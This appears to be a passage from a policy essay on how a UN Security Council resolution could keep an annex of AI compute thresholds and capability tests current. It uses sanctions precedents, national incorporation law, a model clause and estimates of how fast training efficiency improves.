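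That requires giving governments a chance to speak. "Those who are bound should be heard," the Philippine delegate said in a 2004 Security Council debate, which six states had to request because no rule required one. At a panel later that year, the lawyer Thomas Franck suggested a rule under which the Council would consult other states before adopting any general resolution, with regional groups presenting their views to save time (Chesterman 2006, *The Security Council as World Legislator*). Consulting in this way would improve all four routes and would take little effort. Even all-party amendment, which gives every government a vote, gives developers and scientists no say unless someone asks for their views.

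None of the routes gives a developer access to a court, and no court automatically reviews the Council's decisions. Chesterman lists some indirect checks. The Council's voting rules restrain it, and the General Assembly can censure the Council, ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion or use its control of the UN budget. A tribunal may have to consider the Council's powers while deciding another case, as in *Tadić*. As a last resort, states can refuse to comply. These checks might work against a scandalous decision, but they do not help a start-up whose harmless protein model falls on the wrong side of a threshold.

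Supporters of delegation can reply that the Council keeps the power to overrule any update, and that an outdated definition also undermines what states agreed to. For example, states may have agreed to control models that could help someone make a pathogen, but an old compute threshold would exempt newer models that can do this with less compute.

The risk that a legal definition will become outdated is a good reason to allow some delegation, but it doesn't justify letting the delegate act in secret.

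The power to overrule is also limited, because cancelling an update takes a new resolution. If the update favoured American companies, the United States could veto its repeal. David Caron, an American lawyer, discussed this problem in 1993 as the "reverse veto", where one permanent member can keep an open-ended measure in force after the rest of the Council has stopped supporting it.

### Eleven years on a list

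The Council's terrorism sanctions show what can happen without these protections. In October 2001 a sanctions committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people associated with al-Qaida and the Taliban. Every state had to freeze his money. He got no hearing and no statement of the evidence. Only a government could ask the committee to remove him, and any of the committee's fifteen members could block the request.

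Kadi sued in the EU courts because an EU regulation had put the freeze into effect there. He lost in 2005, but on 3 September 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the regulation as far as it concerned him. The judges said they were reviewing the EU's regulation, not the Council's resolution. They found that the EU had violated his rights to be heard and to effective judicial review. They also described the committee's procedure for removing names as essentially diplomatic, with no real opportunity for listed people to defend themselves.

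The European Commission then sent Kadi a short summary of the UN's reasons and kept him on the EU list. He sued again and won in 2010. The EU's highest court upheld that result in July 2013 because the authorities had not substantiated any of the allegations that were specific enough to answer. The UN committee had already removed him from its own list in October 2012.

The Council had meanwhile improved the procedure in stages. From 2006, listed people could send their own requests to a contact office. In June 2008, the Council told the committee to publish summaries of its reasons and to review every name. The committee finished the review in 2010. It examined 488 names and removed 45, finding those mistakes without the need for a court.

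In December 2009 the Council created an Ombudsperson, an independent reviewer who hears requests for removal from this list. At first the Ombudsperson could only report to the committee, which still needed consensus to remove anyone. In June 2011 the Council changed the rule so that if the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off after 60 days unless all fifteen committee members vote to keep it or one of them refers the case to the Council.

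By the early 2020s the office had finished roughly ninety cases, and about two-thirds had ended in removal. The committee had not overturned any recommendation to remove a name, whereas previously one member's objection could keep a name on the list. This record suggests that reversing a default can do more than asking governments to be reasonable.

The office also has weaknesses. It covers only one sanctions list, and the post was vacant for almost a year in 2017 and 2018. The Ombudsperson must arrange access to secret evidence with each government separately. In the 2013 judgment, the EU court found that the UN's improved procedure still did not amount to effective judicial protection.

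An AI committee would face the most similar problem if it listed a company, or a category with only one member. Listing a general category, such as models trained on viral sequences, wouldn't accuse anyone, so a court would probably demand less. But secret evidence would pose the same difficulty, because evaluators can't publish the questions in a weapons test. The resolution should therefore guarantee an independent reviewer access to the full test results from the start.

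### How EU and American courts limit delegation

Over decades, courts in the EU and the United States have developed rules on how much power a lawmaker may delegate. These rules don't bind the Security Council, but they are useful to a drafter because they come from disputes over technical decisions.

The European rule on delegation comes from a 1958 case about a levy on scrap metal. The executive of the European Coal and Steel Community had let two private bodies run the scheme that charged steelmakers the levy, and an Italian company called Meroni challenged its bill. The Community's court ruled for Meroni, partly because the private bodies did not have to give reasons or face the same judicial review as the executive. The court allowed the executive to delegate clearly defined tasks that it could check against objective criteria, but not broad discretion over policy.

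The EU's highest court was less strict in 2014, when it let the EU's financial markets agency restrict short selling (betting that a price will fall) because the law set detailed conditions and courts could review the agency's decisions. Under either ruling, an outside body could probably apply a method for counting compute. Letting it choose the threshold would be harder to defend unless the resolution set fairly exact conditions.

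EU lawmakers must also decide the essential elements of a law themselves. They may let the Commission change only the other elements, and they must define the aims, content, scope and duration of that power. In 2012 the court annulled rules on patrolling the EU's sea borders because they let border guards stop and search ships and take people to other countries. The judges held that such powers required political choices by the lawmakers. The AI Act lets the Commission change the 10^25 FLOP threshold, so its drafters evidently regarded that number as non-essential. An AI committee could likewise change the number, but only the Council should be able to turn a duty to test models into a ban on using them.

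In the United States, Congress may give rulemaking power to an agency if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. This test is easy to pass. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the Supreme Court has used it to strike down statutes only twice, both times in 1935.

Since the Supreme Court's June 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. *Legal Considerations* gives the example of a dispute over electric motors. In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that a "small electric motor" could have up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower wasn't small. A court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the department, but today it would have to decide for itself which reading was better. Congress can avoid much of this problem by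 expressly telling the agency to define the term. Even then, an agency allowed to update a compute threshold might not be allowed to replace compute with another measure.

A year later, in *Consumers' Research* (June 2025), the Court ruled by six votes to three that a federal agency could rely on a private body's estimates. The Federal Communications Commission collects money from telecoms companies to subsidise phone and internet services. A private non-profit company estimates the cost each quarter, and the Commission uses the estimate to set the contributions. If the Commission does nothing for fourteen days, the new rate takes effect. The Court upheld the arrangement because the company only advises and the Commission can reject its figures.

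The decision gives some support to approval by silence, as long as a public body can actually refuse. But it concerned estimates of a programme's cost, and Congress had already set the programme's purpose. Letting a private body decide which AI models are dangerous, and treating two weeks of silence as the Council's consent, would go much further.

### Safeguards and what they cost in time

The Council could make delegation much easier to defend with seven safeguards. If scientific advice and public comments run at the same time, the safeguards add about 97 days to an ordinary update. The compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 1.3 in that time. In 2017, the Council took 266 days just to adopt a finished list for Iran, so the safeguards need not be the main cause of delay.

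| Safeguard | Delay before an update binds | Other cost |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria for changes | None | Harder negotiations over the resolution |
| Outside scientific advice | 60 days | Money and experts' time |
| Notice and comment | None, if it runs during the same 60 days | Staff to read the comments |
| Published reasons | 7 days | Members must agree on an explanation |
| Right to seek removal | None | About nine months for each case |
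| Expiry of the power to amend | None | A decision every five years |
| Recall by the Council | 30 days | Some good updates may fail |

A purpose clause in the resolution would already limit the annex to AI that gives material help with these weapons. The criteria could also require evidence: "The Committee may change the annex only where evidence shows that it omits AI that gives such help, or includes AI that does not."

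The sixty days for scientific advice match the time the Chemical Weapons Convention gives its Director-General to evaluate a proposal. The advisers should publish what they can, and the Committee should be free to disagree with them if it explains why. The public, including developers who expect the new definition to cover them, can comment during the same sixty days.

The comment period needs a fixed end, as American experience shows. According to *Legal Considerations*, notice-and-comment rulemaking takes from several months to several years, and White House review of important rules typically adds several months. Agencies must respond to the comments, which is fair but slow. The Committee could answer similar objections together in the document that gives its reasons.

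Governments may find it harder to agree on reasons than on a number, because two of them can support the same threshold for incompatible reasons. The scientific advisers could draft the explanation, which would become official unless the Committee replaced it within seven days. The draft should include the evaluators' list of existing models that the change would add or remove.

For removals, the drafter can copy the Ombudsperson's reversed default. A developer would apply to an independent reviewer, and a recommendation to remove an entry would take effect after 60 days unless all fifteen members opposed it. The Ombudsperson's procedure takes about nine months if nobody extends the deadlines. The controls should stay in force during the review so that the developer of a dangerous model gains nothing by applying, although the developer of a harmless one would lose most of a year. To prevent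 a permanent member from using its veto to protect a mistaken entry, the drafter should either leave out the option of referring a case to the Council or provide that the entry lapses unless the Council votes to keep it.

An expiry date is useful for the Committee's power to amend, but risky for the controls. Algeria asked for a sunset clause on the 1540 Committee in 2004, and the Council gave the committee a two-year mandate. It has extended that mandate repeatedly, most recently to November 2032. The duties on states have no end date. An AI resolution could grant the power to amend for five years and renew it automatically unless enough members object, as the EU does with the Commission's powers under the AI Act. If renewal required a new resolution, one veto could stop the annex from being updated.

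Recall needs a similar rule to get around the reverse veto. Caron suggested that a resolution set a different voting rule for ending its own measures. For an AI annex, an update could take effect after 30 days unless seven of the Council's fifteen members objected in writing. Seven is the fewest members who can keep a resolution from getting the nine votes it needs. The Council accepted an unusual default of this kind in its 2015 Iran resolution, which would restore the old sanctions after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

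The five permanent members would probably each want the power to recall an update alone. If the drafter has to concede this, a member that recalls an update should at least have to object publicly and give reasons.

There may not be time for these steps when a model is dangerous. American agencies can skip notice and comment for "good cause", and in October 2023 the Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule on selling advanced AI chips to China. An AI committee could likewise make an urgent change immediately and take comments afterwards. To keep officials from treating every change as urgent, the change should lapse after 97 days unless the committee has completed the ordinary steps.

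## Carrying each update into national law

A change to the annex binds states first, and an AI developer normally has no new duty until its own country changes its law. The Security Council leaves that step to each government. In resolution 1540, reprinted in the UN disarmament office's *1540 Committee* (2008), the Council told states to adopt laws against proliferation "in accordance with their national procedures".

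The gap between an international update and the matching change in national law can last for months, even when everyone agrees on the update. The Chemical Weapons Convention's new entries for Novichok nerve agents bound every party from 7 June 2020. The United States added them seven months later, in January 2021, to the regulations that American companies follow.

Some constitutions make international obligations part of national law automatically, but an obligation such as "All States shall control AI models" would still need a national statute. It directs governments to act but contains no rule a judge could apply to a company and no penalty to impose.

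### One update from decision to compliance

In December 2019 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the export control group that covers computers and software, agreed changes to their list. One change placed controls on forensic tools that bypass a computer's login and copy its data. Wassenaar's decisions are political promises, but countries then take much the same national steps as they would for a binding annex.

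| Date | Step | Days since the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2019 | Wassenaar's members agree the changes | 0 |
| 5 October 2020 | US controls on six of the technologies take effect | 305 |
| 7 October 2020 | The European Commission adopts a new EU list | 307 |
| 14 December 2020 | The EU publishes the list in its official languages | 375 |
| 15 December 2020 | EU exporters must comply | 376 |
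| 29 March 2021 | US rules carrying out most of the other changes take effect | 480 |

Most of the delay in the EU came in the ten months before the Commission acted. The European Parliament and the member governments then had two months to object. Exporters had one day after publication to comply, though they could have read Wassenaar's own list a year earlier.

The American delay is more surprising, because Congress exempted export controls from the usual duty to invite public comments first. If an AI annex took 480 days to reach national law, the compute needed for a given capability would fall to about a quarter in the meantime, at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated.

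New versions of the EU list took effect in December 2019, December 2020, January 2022, January and May 2023, November 2024 and November 2025. The EU updates the list about once a year out of habit, as its dual-use regulation sets no yearly deadline. Almost eighteen months passed between the May 2023 and November 2024 versions.

The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) says that the EU carries out the groups' commitments "in a uniform manner". That is true of the common list, but the 27 member states do the licensing and enforcement, as Bromley and Brockmann point out in *A Tale of Two Systems*, whereas the United States has a single set of controls.

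### Laws that follow a list automatically

A country can avoid most of this delay by passing one law that refers to the annex as amended from time to time. Whether its lawyers will allow that depends on the country and on who writes the rule.

| Type of rule | Can it follow later versions of an outside document? | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| US federal regulation | No | The agency must adopt each new version |
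| US federal statute | Yes | Congress has to provide for it |
| UK regulation | Sometimes | An Act of Parliament should authorise it |
| Canadian federal regulation | Yes, since 2015 | The document must be accessible |
| Australian federal regulation | Not normally | The parent Act can allow it |

American agencies have to cite a particular version of an external standard, but Congress has more freedom, as Van Arsdale and Frazier explain. Its definition of "drug" in the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act refers to the United States Pharmacopeia, a book of standards for medicines that a private organisation publishes and revises. A new entry in the book can therefore make a substance a "drug" in law.

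Congress was more careful with toys. In 2008 it turned the toy safety standard of ASTM International, a private standards body, into federal law. Under the same law, ASTM notifies the Consumer Product Safety Commission of each revision, which becomes compulsory 180 days after the notice unless the Commission rejects it within 90 days on the ground that it doesn't improve safety. The 2023 edition took effect this way on 20 April 2024.

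This would work well for an AI annex if the national law left out the power to reject, because a government can't refuse an update that the Council has made binding. The law could keep the 180 days, which give companies a date to plan for.

British ministers who write regulations generally need Parliament's permission to refer to future versions of an outside document, because otherwise they would be passing on a power that Parliament gave them. For example, the international rules on safety at sea change so often that the government fell behind in copying the amendments into British regulations, so in 2015 Parliament let ministers refer to shipping agreements as modified from time to time.

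Canada passed a general law on the subject in the same year. Regulators there can usually choose between a dated version of an outside document and the document as amended. They must make sure people can access it, and a court can't convict anyone under a document that was not accessible.

In Australia, a regulation may incorporate an Act of Parliament as amended over time, but it may incorporate other documents only as they stood when the regulation took effect, unless the parent Act says otherwise.

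Writing "as amended from time to time" in the resolution therefore won't make updates to the annex take effect automatically in every country's law. The Council could instead require each state to pass, within a year, a law that automatically adopts each update. Parliaments would probably accept this more readily if the resolution's purpose clause limited the annex to AI that helps with weapons, since they would know in advance roughly what they were agreeing to.

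### How long agencies take when nothing is automatic

Updates can take years where an agency has to write a new rule for each one. Van Arsdale and Frazier, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, report that estimates from several American agencies range from six months to more than four years. The Food and Drug Administration puts its average at 3.5 years and the Department of Transportation at 1.5. The compute needed for a given AI capability would fall about 47-fold in 3.5 years and about fivefold in 1.5.

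These averages cover rules of every size, many of them far more complicated than a new number in an annex. A small change to a definition or list should take less time, but it doesn't always. American regulators keep a list of "select agents", dangerous pathogens and toxins that laboratories may hold only under strict controls, and must by law review it every two years. In March 2020 they asked for comments on removing some species of *Brucella*, bacteria that mainly infect livestock, and the removal took effect in January 2025.

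US regulators can update a list quickly when they are worried. In November 2021 they added laboratory-made hybrids of the two SARS coronaviruses to the federal list of select agents and toxins, with immediate effect, and took public comments afterwards. The "good cause" exception allows them to do this when the normal procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest.

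The exception also applies outside emergencies. In 1992, according to Van Arsdale and Frazier, a federal appeals court considered the case of an agency that had relied on it for decades to issue weekly limits on farm produce sales. The agency couldn't predict the weather and the market a month ahead, so a month's notice would have defeated the purpose of the limits. Someone could make a similar argument about AI, but it is weaker when the Committee has spent two months consulting on an update before the agency starts.

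A legislature can also authorize shortcuts in advance, which is safer than relying on a judge to accept an agency's reasons for taking them. It can set a deadline for the final rule, shorten the comment period, or let the agency publish a binding rule first and hear comments later. *Legal Considerations* notes that the legislature can also waive White House review of important rules. Where a national rule only repeats what the annex requires, a second round of comments would achieve little, because the agency cannot change those requirements.

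The old definition should stay in force until the new one is ready. Under the final version of SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, if the state agency had not adopted a new compute threshold by January 2027, the original definition would have continued to apply until it did.

### Convicting someone under a list that has just changed

Suppose a country's law automatically follows the annex. If the Committee adds a protein-design model to the annex on a Monday and a student shares the model that Friday, can a court convict the student?

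A court certainly can't convict the student for sharing the model the week before. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which most states have joined, forbids punishing people for acts that were not crimes when they did them. The case is harder if the student shared the model on Friday. In general, a court may convict if the student could have found out that sharing it was now a crime, but courts have attached several conditions.

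In May 2020, the European Court of Human Rights gave an opinion on offences defined by reference to another text, at the request of Armenia's Constitutional Court. The request arose from the prosecution of former president Robert Kocharyan for overthrowing the constitutional order, an offence that referred to articles of the constitution. The judges accepted such definitions provided that people reading both texts, with a lawyer's help if necessary, could foresee what was criminal. They also said that the other text must not extend the offence beyond what the criminal law sets out.

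The second condition is awkward for an annex whose purpose is to cover new things. If the statute only makes it a crime to supply anything in the annex, the Committee decides what the crime is. A better statute would itself forbid anyone without a licence from supplying AI that materially helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, and the annex would identify the models that meet this description.

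Germany's Constitutional Court took a similar view in 2016, when it struck down a criminal provision on beef labels because the statute let a ministry decide which breaches of EU labelling rules were crimes, so readers couldn't tell from the statute what it punished. In 2020 the court upheld a comparable arrangement in food law, where lawmakers had described the forbidden conduct more fully.

The closest British case is *HM Treasury v Ahmed* (January 2010). Under a 2006 order, anyone listed by the UN Security Council's committee on al-Qaida and the Taliban automatically had their assets frozen in Britain, and dealing with their money was a crime. The Supreme Court quashed this part of the order. It had been made under a short, very generally worded Act of 1946, and the judges held that the Act didn't let ministers take away a listed person's access to a court.

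The court did not rule out an automatic link authorised by Parliament. In 2018 Parliament expressly authorised sanctions regulations that cover people as soon as the UN names them. The Financial Action Task Force expects states to freeze the money of people on the UN's terrorism lists, ideally within hours, which is practically impossible without an automatic link. An AI statute should likewise authorise such a link explicitly and include a way to challenge an entry.

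A government must also publish the list. In September 2005, security staff at Vienna airport told a passenger, Gottfried Heinrich, that he couldn't take tennis rackets into the cabin. The EU had put its list of banned articles in a secret annex. In 2009, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an unpublished annex could not bind passengers. Under this rule, a state could keep secret the questions it uses to test a model's weapons capabilities, but not the fact that the model is covered.

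Publishing a rule in the wrong language may not be enough to make it enforceable. When the Czech Republic joined the EU in 2004, many EU regulations had not yet appeared in Czech in the Official Journal. Customs officers fined a Czech wine importer, Skoma-Lux, under one of them. The EU court held in 2007 that the authorities couldn't enforce the regulation against companies before its publication in Czech, even if those companies could have read it in another language.

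The same court later dealt with two people whom German prosecutors accused of collecting money for a Turkish militant group on the EU's terrorist list. In June 2010 it ruled that the group's listing had been invalid until June 2007 because the EU had given no reasons for it. A properly reasoned decision in 2007 couldn't make the earlier listing a valid basis for a conviction. If an AI committee doesn't publish its reasons, prosecutors may find out years later that they can't rely on an entry.

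Even with proper publication, it would be harsh to punish someone for missing an update published the day before. Germany's foreign trade act of 2013 protected people who unknowingly broke a new EU trade restriction, if they acted before the end of the second working day after its publication. In the United States, a violation of export controls is a crime only if it is wilful, though officials can impose civil fines without proving wilfulness. An AI law could combine the two approaches by requiring companies to comply from the first day, but requiring prosecutors to prove that the accused knew, or deliberately avoided knowing, that the annex covered the model.

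Possession needs its own rule, because someone who legally downloaded a model in March may still have it on a laptop when the annex starts to cover it in June. Punishing that person for keeping the file after June is not strictly retroactive, but many people won't remember that they have it, so the law should give them time to delete it or apply for a licence. The developer who published the model in March can't be punished for publishing it, and later updates to the annex can't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

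Prosecutors can also lose cases when one version replaces another. A German statute began to refer to the EU's new market abuse rules on 2 July 2016, but most of these rules didn't apply until 3 July. Defendants argued that insider trading had been legal for a day and that they should benefit from the gap, even for trades made years earlier. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected the argument in January 2017. To prevent a similar dispute over AI, a national law should state that each version of the annex applies until the next one does, and that removing a model from the annex doesn't excuse earlier offences.

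### How many states have carried out resolution 1540

Twelve years after the UN Security Council adopted resolution 1540, the 1540 Committee counted 30,632 measures in its country tables out of a possible 64,076, or 48%, according to the Council's *Review of the status of implementation of UN SC resolution 1540 (2004)* (2016).

| Region | Share of possible measures recorded in 2016 |
|---|---|
| Western European and other states | 85% |
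| Eastern Europe | 80% |
| Asia-Pacific | 41% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 39% |
| Africa | 28% |

The average state had 159 of a possible 332 measures, up from 134 in 2011. At five more a year, it would need about another 35 years to reach all 332. These figures make the record look somewhat worse than it is, because a country without nuclear material has little use for some of the measures. The count is also rough, because some of the measures the committee's experts added were in laws from before 2010 that the previous tables had missed.

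But some of the gaps concern the simplest duties. A state can outlaw the making of biological weapons by non-state actors without a list or a laboratory. The UN Security Council review found such a law in 129 of 193 states, and penalties or other enforcement measures in only 105.

National control lists are harder because a state has to keep revising them. The committee wants states' lists to match the relevant treaties and arrangements, so that a smuggler can't get around one country's controls by going through another. A high count of measures doesn't show that the lists match or are up to date.

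The committee's information also goes out of date. Governments had sent it 430 reports by April 2016, but 331 of these had arrived before the end of 2008. Sixty-three states, about a third of the UN's members, had reported only once, and another 17 had never reported. The experts increasingly relied on official information they could find publicly.

Lack of staff explains much of this. *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a case study by the American think tank Stimson Center, describes small administrations trying to keep up with overlapping treaties, UN resolutions and export control lists. Countries also disagree about which laws are "appropriate" and "effective", the resolution's words. The committee's experts have no mandate to tell a state how best to carry out the resolution. In 2011 the Council asked the committee to consider a technical guide, but it never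 appeared.

Many countries have named an official as a point of contact for the resolution. When researchers surveyed 105 of these officials, only 34 replied, and many of them had difficulty with reporting or were unsure of their role. An AI committee that emailed each new version of the annex to a similar network would be relying on officials who may not know they are responsible for acting on it.

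### Several versions in force at once

Suppose the Committee updates the annex every year, and some countries adopt each version in three months while others take three and a half years. Four or five versions will then be in force around the world at any time. If the newest version covers models trained with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP and the oldest covers only those above 10^26, a company can legally release a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP from the slowest country, just as it could from a country that had opted out.

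National differences also burden honest companies. A developer with offices in four countries has to follow four versions of the definition, or apply the strictest one everywhere. Exporters already face this problem within the EU, even though it has a common list. The National Law Review reports that eleven member states require permission for some transfers within the EU that the common rules allow without it.

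The Council could reduce the number of versions by setting one compliance date for everybody. Each update might apply 180 days after the Committee's decision, the same period as in the chemical convention and the American toy law. The compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 1.7 in that time. That is a real drawback, but countries that move early gain little while a dangerous model remains legal elsewhere. For an urgent entry, the Council could require developers to secure the model at once and delay criminal penalties until day 180.

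A common date only works if countries can read the text well before it. The UN has six official languages, and most governments need a translation into another one. The drafter can reduce the translation work by putting numbers, chemical names and model identifiers in tables, which need hardly any translating, and by keeping explanations out of the binding text. The Committee should publish all six versions on the same day and start the 180 days then, so that a government that needs another language has the full period to translate the text.

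Countries with few lawyers also need a statute they can copy. Non-governmental groups have drafted model laws for resolution 1540, and the Stimson Center ran a pilot project, mainly in the Caribbean, in which lawyers and students prepared prototype legislation for free. A model AI law would need to be written only once if it automatically adopted updates to the annex. Countries with strict rules on references, such as Australia, would need their own variants.

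The UN should keep one public register with the current annex, every earlier version and the dates on which each applied. Courts would need the earlier versions to try cases that arose under them. The register should also show when each state adopted each update, so that a company could look up its duties in a new market and other governments could see which states were late.

Most of this information exists for resolution 1540, but not in one convenient place. *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 Implementation* (2024) notes that national reports, the committee's tables, action plans and the full texts of the laws cited in the tables are public, and that non-governmental organisations have sorted them by country and technology. An AI register could collect and sort this information from the start. It could also have legal force, along the lines of the Canadian rule, if each state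 agreed not to convict anyone over an entry that was missing from the register on the day of the offence.

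## Drafting a combined clause and testing it

A drafter could combine these methods in a one-page clause. The version below is an illustration, and no government or organisation has proposed it. In it, "the Committee" has the same fifteen members as the Security Council, and "the Panel" is a group of independent evaluators.

1. All States shall control AI that could materially help a non-State actor to make, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, compared with what that actor could do without AI.
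2. The Annex dated 1 March 2028 sets out criteria for identifying this AI, and AI that meets any one of them is covered.
3. At least once a year, the Panel shall review every criterion and test method, propose any changes that sentence 1 requires, publish its evidence and reasons, and take public comments for 60 days.
4. The Committee adopts the Panel's final proposal if no member objects or places a hold within five working days, and the change enters the Annex 30 days later unless seven Council members object in writing.
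5. If a member does object or place a hold, and the Committee does not adopt an agreed alternative within 90 days, the Panel's proposal enters the Annex unless seven Council members have objected in writing; this rule applies to every update.
6. The powers in sentences 3 to 5 last until 1 March 2033 and then renew for five years at a time, unless seven Council members object in writing after a published review; States' duties continue under the latest Annex in either case.

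Other parts of the resolution would ban deliberate misuse, give states 180 days to put each change into national law, and let developers appeal to an independent reviewer.

### Why each sentence is there

Only a new resolution can change Sentence 1. The sentence keeps the duty tied to weapons even if a measurement stops working, as MTOPS did for supercomputers, and it stops the Committee from gradually turning the Annex into a general AI law. But the word "materially" is too vague for a company to tell from this sentence alone whether its model is covered.

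The purpose might attract wide support. India rejected standards prescribed from outside in 2004, but on 24 November 2026 it told the Council that misuse of AI by terrorists and other non-state actors was "a matter of grave concern" (ETV Bharat, *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts*, 2026). India also warned against letting technology deepen global inequalities, so it could support sentence 1 and still dispute the Annex.

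The date in sentence 2 shows which version applies. The words "any one of them" mean that AI meeting one criterion stays covered even if another criterion is outdated. The North Korea committee's list of September 2017 is a precedent for listing software. It included "software for neutronic calculations", as The Garden Island, a Hawaiian newspaper, reported. Some researchers would object to putting any compute number in the Annex. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes one of them, Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". That is a good argument against using compute alone, but a weaker one against a number that is reviewed every year and used alongside a capability test.

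Sentence 3 makes someone responsible for noticing when the Annex is out of date. Nobody inside the UN has had that responsibility for the North Korean lists since 2024. The sentence also covers test methods, because a threshold is of little use if the method for measuring it is outdated. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) likewise recommends regular updates to thresholds and accounting standards.

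But the Panel may not be independent. In 2018 the eight experts on the North Korea panel included one from each of the five permanent members, according to Security Council Report. Governments would probably want the same arrangement for AI, and an American or Chinese expert might be reluctant to propose a change that mainly affected companies at home.

Under sentence 4, routine changes don't have to wait for a meeting. The risk is that countries may stay silent only because nobody read the proposal. A small country's mission to the UN may have no one who can assess a biological test protocol in five working days. The 60-day comment period helps, as long as the Panel doesn't rewrite the proposal at the end of it.

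Sentence 5 supplies the backstop that the yearly updates of the North Korean lists lacked in 2016 and 2017. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2375 (2017)* used a different trigger for ships, telling the committee to update that list whenever it learned of more violations. The committee named four ships on 10 October 2017 and four more on 28 December. This suggests that a committee responds better to new information than to a calendar date, though the evidence is weak because ships are easier to list than categories of equipment. In the model clause, the Panel's proposal supplies the new information. The obvious objection is that sentence 5 takes away each permanent member's veto over updates, and any of the five could veto the whole resolution to prevent that.

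Sentence 6 makes the Council reconsider the arrangement every five years without putting the controls at risk. Automatic renewal could turn the review into a formality, but a review that depends on agreement may not happen at all. In November 2026 the review conference for the UN convention on certain conventional weapons ended without reviewing how states were implementing it, which the UN's disarmament chief called "very unfortunate", according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026).

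### What a late threshold costs

If training efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, a threshold *t* years out of date is too high by a factor of *g^t*. The 2024 estimate of *g* used so far is about 3. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) got about 6 by a different method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

They combined results from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, *C*, and related it to training compute, *F*, by the formula *C* = *k* log *F* + *b*. The slope *k* is how much the score rises with compute, and *b* reflects the quality of the training methods. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of *e*^(Δ*b*/*k*). With Δ*b* at 0.297 and *k* at 0.168, the factor is about 6. But they could estimate *k* from only three families of Meta's Llama models. Using the newest family alone would give a factor of 20,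 and the whole range runs from 1 to 50.

Other estimates differ even more. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts progress at about 1.6 times a year when the amount of data and the size of the model stay fixed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a guess of 10 times, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives 60. The table shows how many times too high a threshold would be after three delays: the 18 days the North Korea committee spent on lists in 2006 and 2017, the 266 days the Council took to adopt a finished list for Iran, and the nine years to October 2026 in which the newest North Korean list did not change.

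| Efficiency gain per year (*g*) | 18 days late | 266 days late | 9 years late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.02 | 1.4 | 69 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 2.2 | About 20,000 |
| 6 | 1.09 | 3.7 | About 10 million |
| 10 | 1.12 | 5.4 | 1 billion |
| 60 | 1.22 | 20 | About 10^16 |

Suppose a threshold of 10^26 FLOP was correct on the day of a proposal. After 266 days, the same capability takes 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP if *g* is 3, or 2.7 × 10^25 if *g* is 6.

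The speed of the decision matters whichever estimate is right. Even on the highest estimate, an 18-day decision leaves the threshold 1.22 times too high, which is a smaller error than the 1.4 times left by a 266-day decision on the lowest estimate.

The nine-year figures are only illustrative. The frozen list covers items related to conventional arms and has no AI threshold. Nobody in 2017 had trained a model with close to 10^26 FLOP, so we don't know what such a model could have done. At a sixfold gain a year, 10^19 FLOP would now be enough to match that model. This is less than half the compute used in 2017 to train the larger version of the original transformer, a translation model.

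Errors in the yearly rate also compound. Estimates of threefold and sixfold yearly gains differ by a factor of 2 after one year but 512 after nine. Epoch AI's author raises a similar doubt about his own guess. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain would make the later model's training about a million times more efficient, although the two designs don't look that different. He suspects that better training data explains much of the gain. Gundlach and colleagues add that the rate depends on the older method chosen as the baseline, because progress can look exponential against one and zero against another.

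### A training method that needs a tenth of the compute

Suppose the Annex covers any model that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train or that passes a weapons capability test. Researchers then publish a method that reaches the same capability with 10^25 FLOP. If training efficiency normally triples each year, that is about two years of progress at once. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that, at this rate, a model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024, a number far more organisations can obtain.

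A model trained this way is covered at once if it passes the capability test, since sentence 2 requires only one criterion. But the developer may see no reason to test a model so far below the compute threshold. The Panel therefore has to lower that threshold to restore the early warning.

| Day | What happens | Who can respond |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Researchers publish the method | Anyone can try it |
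| 30 | The Panel confirms the result and proposes a lower threshold | Governments, companies and the public, for 60 days |
| 90 | The Panel sends the Committee its final proposal | Any Committee member can object or place a hold |
| 97 | The Committee adopts it, if no member has acted | Seven Council members can stop it |
| 127 | The new threshold enters the Annex | Developers can apply to the independent reviewer |
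| 307 | Developers must comply under national law | Developers can challenge their own government in court |

Thirty days is probably too short to confirm the result, because savings measured in a small experiment may not hold for a large model. Gundlach and colleagues found that transformers needed 7.9 times less compute than an older design to reach one level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. A full-size training run would be slow and expensive, so the Panel may have to act on an estimate.

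The proposed number should also allow for the delay. By day 307 the compute needed would have fallen by a further factor of 2.5 if *g* is 3, or 4.5 if it is 6. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would be out of date by the time developers had to comply, so the Panel should propose something between 2 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^24. Developers of harmless models would object to a number based on a forecast, and some would be right that it covered them too early.

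None of this helps if somebody publishes a dangerous model on day 60. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive.

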